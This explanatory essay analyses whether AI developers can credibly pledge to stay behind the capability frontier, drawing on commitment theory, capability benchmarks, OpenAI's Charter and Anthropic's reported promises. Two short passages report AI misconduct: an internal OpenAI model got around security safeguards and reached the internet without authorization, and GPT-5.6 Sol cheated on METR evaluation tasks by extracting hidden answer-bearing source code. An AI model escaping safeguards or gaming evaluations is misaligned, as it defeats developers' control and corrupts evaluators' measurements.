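# Can a frontier AI developer credibly promise to follow rather than lead?

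## What a pledge to follow is, and why a developer would make one

A non-advancement pledge is a promise by a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) not to be the first to advance the technology's general capability. The company may still build very strong systems, as long as someone else does so first.

A developer that pledges to follow promises not to advance the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability reached so far. A model (the program that results from training a computer system on large amounts of data) advances the frontier if it is generally better than its predecessors at tasks such as writing software, reasoning through scientific problems and drafting documents, so a program that is only better at chess does not count. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near this level, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Lawmakers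 would need a more precise definition, and Anthropic (2026) suggested one in a set of legislative proposals that combines dangerous capability with thresholds for revenue and spending.

Developers do not release everything they build, so there are two frontiers. The public frontier includes only released models, while the internal frontier also includes unreleased ones. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on April 7, 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anyone comparing only released models that week would have placed the frontier lower than Anthropic's engineers did.

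### The case for staying close behind

The argument for such a pledge begins with the claim that safety research on small models is not enough. Anthropic made this claim in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and gave several reasons for it. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques, such as Constitutional AI (a model corrects its own answers against written principles) and debate (models argue opposing sides before a judge), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a technique behaves as models grow, because the models that worry them most have yet to be built. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of it.

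The same statement also gives the opposing consideration. Anthropic wrote that rapid progress may trigger competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety research on powerful models could itself hasten this. Readers who discussed the statement online explained that knowing something is possible is often most of what a rival needs to copy it, so even a leak can set other teams to work. One commenter ranked a developer's options from least to most likely to speed up the field: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers.

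Together, the two considerations favor a position near the front, where the research stays relevant, but not at it, where rivals would have something new to chase. Anthropic did not go that far in its 2023 text, where it wrote of a "difficult trade-off" and "a balancing act". A commenter reported hearing an employee say something like "near the front but not at it", and what the company promised remains in dispute.

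The inference can be disputed on several grounds. Another commenter granted, for the sake of argument, that safety research needs evidence from real models, but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can predict when a new ability will emerge, the prudent course is to stop scaling and study how abilities arose in existing models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given this view some support, perhaps unintentionally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, whereas the models of 2023 had been too weak to teach much about either. If he is right, a model somewhat behind the newest would now serve many research purposes, and the research case for building models at the frontier is weaker than it was.

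There is also an argument for leading outright. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company can move the rest of the industry toward better safety practices, and that it has more influence from first place. Part of the evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates tell the employers they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those employers become much more interested in it. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company that does not lead can still influence others, though less strongly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz emphasized this last concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that it isn't worth racing toward more powerful AI for influence that a company could also have from second place. The argument for leading therefore depends on how the extra influence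 from being first compares with the extra acceleration it causes. Both are hard to measure because they depend on other companies' decisions.

### Training, using and releasing

A promise not to go first has to specify what the developer won't do first. The developer could promise not to train a model more capable than any in existence, not to use one inside the company, or not to release one. These promises run from strictest to loosest. A company that never trains such a model cannot use or release it, but a company that promises only not to release one may still train it and use it internally.

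Training is the earliest point at which a developer can stop, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently paused there. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage of training, until at least January 2027. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorization. Both delays were responses to safety and security concerns, not promises to stay behind a rival, and would have made as much sense for a company with no competitors.

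Internal use now matters more because models do much of the work of building their successors. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. A developer that kept such a model off the market could still use it to pull further ahead. Amodei addressed this in his November essay by promising a short wait. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of its work on more capable successors for the first 14 days. The promise assumes that the company will train such models, so it slows a leader but does not commit it to follow. The delay is also short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the waiting periods would total 84 days over six generations of models. Amodei would like a rule of 60 to 90 days per model, but for all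 frontier developers at once.

A promise about release is the easiest to check because everyone can see when a model is released. But it only keeps the developer from advancing the public frontier. The developer could keep the promise while its own engineers worked every day with the strongest model in the world.

### Promises that sound similar

Many frontier developers have adopted risk-threshold policies, which differ from a pledge to follow because they are triggered by danger, whatever rivals have or have not built. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies and found a common pattern. The developer tests whether a model is approaching capabilities that could enable severe harm. If it is, the developer guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely and adds safeguards to its deployment, and if those measures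 fall short, it halts. A company far ahead of everyone can therefore comply by having good enough safeguards, while a company in last place may have to stop. The commitments that Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others signed at the AI Seoul Summit, which ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* describes, are of this kind. So is the one definite promise that Anthropic's 2023 statement foreshadowed, to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, an idea that became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

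Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, and in the debate of 2026 it has mostly meant all developers doing so together. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By mid-September, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Pacing can slow every company without changing their order, whereas a non-advancement pledge fixes one company's place in that order and lets whoever is in front set the speed. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued against acting alone because a pause by a single developer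 would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation it thought necessary. On this view, a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme that falls between a risk threshold and pacing. If one developer's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause certain work, and the others would pause too when they heard about it.

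Some companies follow without promising anything. A fast follower lets a rival pay to find out what works and then matches it, which can be the more comfortable position. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about markets with few sellers in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a paper about negotiation in general. He remarked that setting prices may be an unprofitable role that small firms avoid and the large firm has to accept. From outside, a developer that holds back on principle looks just like one that follows because it is cheaper, or one that cannot do any better, because each releases a model somewhat weaker than the leader's. The difference shows only when the developer could go first, which is also the only time a pledge would affect what it does.

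### Why a sincere promise may not be believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Schelling's essay explains the idea with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I will pay no more than $16,000" achieves little, since the seller knows that the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $19,000 would now cost the buyer $24,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them. The seller can see this and has reason to believe the buyer's statement, so the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more.

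Without some such arrangement, a promise may be cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that the sender loses nothing by sending. Even a sincere pledge to stay behind the frontier can be cheap talk, because a developer with no intention of keeping it could issue the same statement just as easily. Reputation can make breaking a pledge more damaging to the developer. Schelling thought that a loud declaration might be commitment enough if retreat would bring an intolerable loss of standing, but only where both the original position and the outcome are public. Law can also make breaking a pledge more damaging. Companies have what Schelling called the "right" to be sued, which is valuable because nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them without it. But when a company makes a pledge in a blog post or an interview, rivals, recruits and officials may all rely on it, often without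 any of them having a clear claim if the company changes course.

Even someone who makes a promise sincerely may later have good reason to break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-meaning planner will often abandon the best plan, and that others will expect this. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It announces that it will put up no dams or levees, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once houses stand there, the government will do better to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put up levees.

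The general version has two periods. People make a decision, x₁, in the first, and the government chooses a policy, π₂, in the second. Because x₁ depends on what people expect π₂ to be, the best plan made in advance accounts for that influence. A government that chooses again in the second period treats x₁ as settled and ignores the influence. The two choices agree only if expectations about π₂ do not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect welfare. When the choices differ, economists call the original plan time-inconsistent. The Nobel committee pointed out in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that this problem can arise even when the government and citizens share the same aims and no unforeseen shock occurs.

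A developer can find itself in the government's position. Suppose it announces that it will not go first. Engineers who care about safety join it, officials trust it, and rivals perhaps feel less hurry. Some years later it has a better model than anything on the market. It has already benefited from the pledge, so it now compares only what it would gain by going ahead, g, with what it would lose by breaking the pledge, c. It keeps the pledge if c is larger than g on that day, whatever the two were when it made the promise, and g can grow a great deal in the meantime. Fortune (2026) described two leading developers in September 2026 competing to appear the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they would lose customers to a more capable rival.

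The parallel is not exact, since the government faces many households, while a developer faces a few powerful rivals that can make and break pledges of their own. A developer may also drop a pledge because circumstances changed in ways it could not have foreseen, which is a different failing, though outsiders will struggle to tell the two apart. But in both cases, a promise that others expect to be broken loses much of its effect. Rivals who expect g to exceed c will not slow down in the first place, so a sincere developer has good reason to want a way to make its pledge binding.

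### What to ask of a pledge

Schelling lists a country's agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible" among the promises whose fulfillment nobody can reliably observe. A company's stated wish not to speed up AI progress has the same defect. To make a breach identifiable, a pledge must specify which act it covers, whether it refers to the public or the internal frontier, and how much improvement counts as going further. If these limits are vague, everyone who would rather avoid a confrontation can agree that nobody has quite crossed them.

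Restraint is harder to observe than action, because an outsider would have to know what the developer could have done instead. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies. It had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had added anything, and the plan was hard to believe. For AI, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) recommends that companies state before training what level of capability they expect, so that others can compare this with what follows. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who could look at training and internal use directly.

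The penalty for breaking a pledge needs the same scrutiny, including who can waive it. In Schelling's house sale, the seller can end the commitment by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A pledge that a company's own management can rewrite is even weaker, because management can change it without paying anyone.

The remaining question is what rivals would do in the meantime. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down, but any developer that slows alone risks defeat. For such cases, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, recommends conditional promises. A company commits to act if it is assured that all other frontier developers will do the same, and it explains what assurance it would accept. A non-advancement pledge is already conditional, because it lets the developer move forward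 as soon as another has. If every frontier developer made and kept such a pledge, the frontier would not advance, but if a single developer did not, that developer would set the pace for the rest.

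## Defining "behind the frontier" so that a pledge can be checked

Outsiders can check a pledge to stay behind the frontier only if it specifies which act it covers, which frontier it refers to, how capability is measured, and how large a step it allows. The developer can set the size of the step as a margin (how far above the best existing model a release may score) or as a lag (how long the developer will wait to match a capability level after someone else first reaches it).

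A company could, for example, name a public index and promise not to release any model that scores more than two points above the best model another company has released. Anyone could then check the promise against published scores. Anthropic's 14-day wait needs an equally precise definition of the frontier, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

### Which act, and compared with whom

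A pledge about release needs to state whether demonstrations and limited previews count, because a developer can make a model known without selling it. A developer that shows a model to journalists or a few customers could claim to have released nothing, even though its rivals have learned what is possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician with a publication date of May 8, 2026, the status "unreleased" and no capability score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports measurements of public models, but it also includes an early version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had disclosed in April without releasing.

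A pledge about training has a different weakness, because nobody knows a model's score before training it. When Epoch AI extended its trend to early December 2026, the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model ran from 165 to 175 points on its index, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the recent rate. A developer that knows its own plans can presumably forecast better, but it could still aim just below the frontier and overshoot. The pledge should specify what happens to a model that turns out too strong, including whether the company may use it internally.

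Whether a release breaks the pledge can depend on whether it is compared with the best public model or the best internal one. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withheld another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a follower had then released a model better than GPT-5 but weaker than the withheld one, it would have advanced the public frontier while staying behind the internal one.

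Counting unreleased models makes a pledge looser, because every strong model that a rival keeps to itself raises the capability level that the developer may release. A developer that wants to move first could also justify doing so with a rumor about a competitor's model. Outsiders can't check the rumor, and the competitor has little reason to confirm or deny it. Comparing only released models avoids this problem. It also stops developers from treating a rival's decision to withhold a dangerous model as permission to release an equivalent.

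Outside evaluators can measure the internal frontier if companies let them in. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimates were about 12 hours for the public frontier and probably 16 or more for the internal one. But by May 19, METR considered none of the internal models it had tested significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones.

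That exercise would need changes before anyone could use it to enforce a pledge. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and could have details redacted. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies' capabilities, but checking whether a developer is behind the frontier requires such comparisons.

### What a capability index measures

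The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single scale. One benchmark is useful only for a while, because once the best models all score near 100% it no longer separates them. In Epoch's statistical model, each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

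A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the available points. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a little extra capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the results of many models, so a good result on a hard benchmark is stronger evidence of capability than a good result on an easy one. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

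Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the top score has risen by 14 points a year. Models of the earlier type had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch's 90% intervals for the strongest recent models extend roughly 3 points either side of the estimate.

Past scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the data behind Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, Gemini scores 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9. In the data Epoch used on September 1, Gemini scores 154.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2. If Google had pledged never to exceed the best public model, it would have broken the pledge according to the first dataset and kept it according to the second.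 A pledge based on the index has to specify which version of the scores counts, such as the first score Epoch publishes after a model's release.

Some objections apply to any single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, concedes that one number cannot cleanly capture capability, but defends using one as a simple starting point that gives results consistent with expert judgment. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure is an interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Epoch intends its scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If Lewis is right, outsiders could still check a two-point margin, but it might permit a trivial improvement at one level and a large one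 at another.

A developer that may choose the index used to check its pledge can pick the one that gives the result it wants. In the September 2026 edition of the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, Claude Opus 5 scores 51 and the older Claude Fable 5 scores 50. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 scores higher, with 162.5 to Opus 5's 161.6. Whether Anthropic exceeded its own previous best when it released Opus 5 in July therefore depends on which index is used.

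In human-preference rankings, people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and a formula converts the votes into ratings. Under the Elo system, a model that leads by d points should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests. A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the votes, and it takes many votes to distinguish that from a tie. The ratings also measure what voters like, so a model can gain points through a pleasant style without becoming better at difficult work. Voters may be unable to judge answers in a specialized field. Epoch leaves these rankings out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

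### Task length as a measure

METR's time horizon has the advantage of a concrete unit. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

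The error is large because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. According to Metavert, the time horizon doubles about every 129 days on METR's current fit, so a factor of two equals more than four months of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 has a central estimate of 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which spans about 15 months of progress at that rate. A measurement this imprecise cannot establish that one company is three months behind another.

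The order of the models also depends on how reliable they have to be. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 12 hours against 6.4, but at 80% Gemini leads, with about 90 minutes against 70.

The measure no longer gives usable numbers for the strongest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the early version of Claude Mythos had reached about 17 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. As of October 2026, METR had logged no update to its public list since May.

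Even a developer acting in good faith may distort the result. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, pointed out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 stood, and that the tasks' topics were public. A company that trained its models on similar problems for commercial reasons would unintentionally lengthen their measured horizon.

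Two respected measures can therefore differ on who is following whom. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 is 3.1 points below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index, but it raised METR's record by 67%, according to Metavert. In October 2026, METR estimated how much AI speeds up research. According to Globaia's summary, METR still left open whether Anthropic had trailed the frontier in 2025, because other companies' earlier models might have been more tuned to the benchmarks.

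### Where the leading developers stood

In Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than one point apart, and the other developers were 5 to 7 points behind. The months in the table come from dividing each gap by the trend of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Highest-scoring model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
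| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.3 | 6.3 |
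| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The difference between the top two is far too small to establish who leads. Their newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53 on the September index from Artificial Analysis. Meta was the next developer, with its newer Muse Spark 1.3 at 48, a better relative position than it had on Epoch's index a few weeks earlier. Google's entry in the table is from its Flash line of smaller models, so the gap may partly reflect what Google had chosen to release by then.

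### Getting ahead without raising the score

A developer can stay within a pledged limit on a general capability index and still be first at something important. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialized models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their field. A company could build the world's best system for finding security flaws and remain behind on the general index because it had not improved the system's other skills. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found that models with openly downloadable weights had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026, while its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A pledge could cover such cases by adding limits for the most dangerous fields, and Epoch already publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

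Price is harder for a pledge to cover. If a follower matches the leader's best model at a tenth of the price, no capability score rises, but many more people can afford that capability, and the leader may lose customers and rush its next model. Cheaper computation can also let customers get better results. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026. The Pro version uses more computation on each answer and scores 3 points higher on Epoch's index. If the cost of running a model falls far enough, customers can get Pro-level answers without a newly trained model.

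New kinds of products may have no benchmark score. A company might connect existing models to tools and to one another to make a system that does a job no AI has done before. Benchmarks for that job usually come later. Artificial Analysis added a test of automating workflows to its index only in September 2026, when companies were already selling AI agents for such work. A pledge based on an index doesn't cover such products, and a developer that wants to include them will have to rely on somebody's judgment, which others can dispute.

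### How much a margin or lag can detect

If a developer pledges to stay three months behind the leader, and the leader's score rises 14 points a year, the developer must score 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points below the leader. If a score can be wrong by 2 points, the estimated lag can be wrong by 2/14 × 12, or about 1.7 months.

Checking the pledge requires two scores, and both can be wrong. If each has an independent error of 2 points, the error in the difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, which is about 2.4 months. That is just small enough to detect a developer that gave up a three-month lag and drew level with the leader, but too large to detect one that cut its lag to six weeks. With an error of 3 points per score, closer to the intervals Epoch reports for the strongest models, the combined error grows to 4.2 points, or 3.6 months, and even a complete breach could be mistaken for measurement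 error. Epoch fits all its scores together, so the two models' errors are probably partly shared, and the uncertainty about the gap may be smaller.

A limit set in points also represents less time when progress speeds up. A two-point gap equaled four months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, but it now equals less than two months.

Measuring the lag from actual release dates requires no assumption about the rate of progress, but a small difference in score can make the lag jump. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, released on August 5, 2026, scored 155.16, a level OpenAI had first reached six months earlier with GPT-5.3 Codex. If it had scored a tenth of a point lower, GPT-5.2 Pro would already have reached its level in December, and the lag would have been almost two months longer. The definition of "matching" makes a similar difference. In Epoch's comparison of open and closed models,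 a model counts as having caught up if it comes out better in at least 5% of the statistical resamples, which gives an average lag of four months. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* notes that the average would rise to six months if the follower's central estimate had to be strictly higher.

### The ratchet and the deadlock

A pledge that allows small advances over the frontier can allow a large advance in total. Suppose two developers each promise not to beat the best existing model by a "meaningful" amount, and both treat 2 points as not meaningful. The first releases a model 2 points above the frontier. That model is now the frontier, so the second may go 2 points higher, and so on. If they release six models a year between them, the frontier can rise by 6 × 2 = 12 points without either developer breaking its promise. That is close to the 14 points that Epoch has measured in a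 market where hardly anyone claims to be holding back.

Actual releases have followed the same pattern. Between October 2025 and June 2026, seven models in turn took first place on Epoch's index, beating the previous record by 0.3, 2.8, 2.0, 1.2, 2.3, 3.2 and 0.8 points. A margin of 3.2 points would have permitted all seven, yet together they raised the frontier 12.5 points above GPT-5 in ten months. Narrowing the margin doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders cannot prove a breach if the margin is smaller than the error in the scores. Claude 3 Opus, whose 2024 release set off a dispute about Anthropic's promises, passed the previous best by only 0.3 points on the same index, far less than the error in its score. If the margin is as large as the error, about 3 points, seven releases could raise the frontier by 21 points.

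One fix is to compare a developer's new model only with other companies' models. OpenAI set five of the seven records, often by beating its own previous best. GPT-5.5 Pro was only 3.2 points above OpenAI's previous best, but it was 5.8 points above the best model from any other company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A rule based on other companies' models would have exposed that lead. It would stop one developer from advancing the frontier alone, but two developers could still advance it by taking turns. To prevent that, a pledge would need a fixed baseline, such as no more than 2 points above the best model available on January 1, whatever anyone releases afterwards. If all developers made that pledge, it would amount to pacing, because it would limit the speed of the whole field.

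A margin of zero creates the opposite problem, because the frontier cannot move if every developer keeps the pledge. If the highest score today is F, every new model must score F or less. Weaker developers can catch up, but no one can go beyond F while the pledges last, even if safety research has made a stronger model acceptable.

If every developer promised to follow, none could move first, and people who want AI development to halt might welcome that. But a company that promises to follow usually expects somebody else to lead, and a universal promise has no rule for who may move next or when. The developers would have to agree on one, for example by allowing a fixed rise each year or by letting an outside body approve each step. Without such a rule, the developer that interprets "behind" most loosely moves first, and the others may then follow it.

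### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made the commitment out of a stated concern that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It said it would work out the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

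The clause in OpenAI's Charter is almost the reverse of a non-advancement pledge. A company that pledges to follow can stay one step behind the leader indefinitely. The Charter lets OpenAI lead for as long as it can, but if a suitable rival gets close to building AGI first, OpenAI may not keep competing from behind.

The clause specifies what OpenAI would do but is vague about nearly everything else. It depends on a rival project's prospects, which OpenAI could not easily assess because it would not normally see the rival's unreleased models and research plans. Judging them also requires a forecast of when AI will outperform people at most economically valuable work, and informed people's forecasts differ by years. OpenAI offered the two-year figure only as an example, so it is not a fixed threshold. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough,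 value-aligned and safety-conscious. A company reluctant to stop could decide that the rival failed any one of these tests.

The clause has no expiry date, and Felstead treated it in 2025 as one of OpenAI's existing public commitments. Anthropic is the most natural candidate for having since met its conditions, because it presents itself as focused on safety and took first place on Epoch's index in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. But the evidence for "before we do" is weak, since Fable 5 led by 0.8 points, well within the error, and by September the two companies were tied on the rival index. First place on an index also doesn't establish that AGI is more likely than not within two years. OpenAI kept competing and released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Fable 5.

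If OpenAI did decide that the moment had come, an agreement to stop competing and help another developer might also raise antitrust problems. Felstead lists restrictions on output and the division of markets among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between AI developers can raise, and both could apply if one of the largest competitors left the field.

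## What Anthropic said about staying behind the frontier, and what it released

Several people believed, after talking with Dario Amodei, that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. Nobody has produced a published promise to that effect. The matter stayed mostly private until March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and described it as leading the frontier. People who thought Amodei had made them this promise then began comparing their recollections.

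The evidence varies in quality. Anyone can still check the exact wording of Anthropic's public statements. The releases are public too, though people disagree about how good each model was. The only evidence of the private conversations is the recollections that Amodei's listeners later made public, and one of those is secondhand.

### Public statements, 2022 and 2023

Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. About a year later, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the host asked how the company saw its place in the race to build larger models. Dario Amodei described a balance. He said Anthropic should build large models because its research needed them, but it "shouldn't be racing ahead or trying to build models that are way bigger" than those of other organizations. He also said it shouldn't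 try to stir up excitement about the latest advances, and that its safety work should use models "reasonably close to state of the art".

This was an opinion about what the company ought to do, and Amodei set no limit that an outsider could check, since "way bigger" leaves room for somewhat bigger. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in the same interview that an organization that did not want to worsen race dynamics had no clear guidelines to follow, so every lab was working them out alone. She contrasted this with her time at the payments company Stripe, where she was aware every day of how financial regulation constrained the business.

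Critics most often quote a sentence from *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's statement of March 2023. In it, the company explained why it generally did not publish its capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks of any kind): "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". After the Claude 3 launch, critics treated these words as a broken promise, and some put them into a song. But the sentence gives a reason for not publishing research. It does not mention product releases, and a wish is weaker than a promise. A company could sincerely wish this and still release the best model on the market because it cared more about something else.

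In the same statement, Anthropic gave an example of a release it had delayed. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy the model, explaining that the gap between Claude and the "public state of the art" had shrunk. On this account, the company had built a model better than those publicly available and waited for others to come closer, which is real restraint, whatever its effect on rivals. But the gap had only shrunk, and Anthropic did not write that it would wait until a competitor had drawn level. Read literally, its test was how large a step a release would be, which resembles a limit on how far ahead it would move more than a rule of always coming second.

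Elsewhere in the statement, Anthropic used stronger wording for a vaguer aim, writing that it "must make every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. It added in the next sentence that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Readers who already expected Anthropic to hold back could find support in this passage, and so could readers who expected it to compete.

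Amodei described the policy again later in 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called Anthropic relatively responsible because "we didn't cause the big acceleration that happened late last year", when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that once the ecosystem had changed, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". This was the closest he came in these years to telling the public about a change of course. The remark is ambiguous, because a company can stay on the frontier by matching the leader or by taking turns in the lead.

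### What three people understood him to have promised

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, said online that he understood Amodei to have made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His comment later disappeared, but others had already copied it. It is unclear from the surviving discussion when he and Amodei talked. One participant asked whether they did so before or after September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy.

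Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. In his account, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but "would only release access to second-best models". It would wait for someone else to raise the level and then catch up. Branwen understood this as a way to avoid fueling a race without becoming irrelevant.

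The third account is second-hand. A critic of Anthropic reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh has given no public account of his own. FTX was a large investor in Anthropic, though another early backer has pointed out that it did not join the first round and bought about $500 million of non-voting shares later. The critic also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many people, including prospective employees, and that some of them now considered Amodei to have gone back on it. Another participant in the discussion recalled people at or close to Anthropic saying that it would not advance the state of the art, but had never asked them for specifics.

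Both first-hand accounts from named sources concern releases. Under either one, Anthropic could still have trained the strongest model in the world, a possibility Branwen's account explicitly includes. Moskovitz's version contains the word "meaningfully", so a launch slightly above the best rival could comply with it. Branwen's is stricter because it limits Anthropic to releasing a second-best model. If Amodei had been reciting a fixed company rule, the two men would more likely have remembered the same one. The difference suggests that each heard him explain a strategy and later reduced it to a rule.

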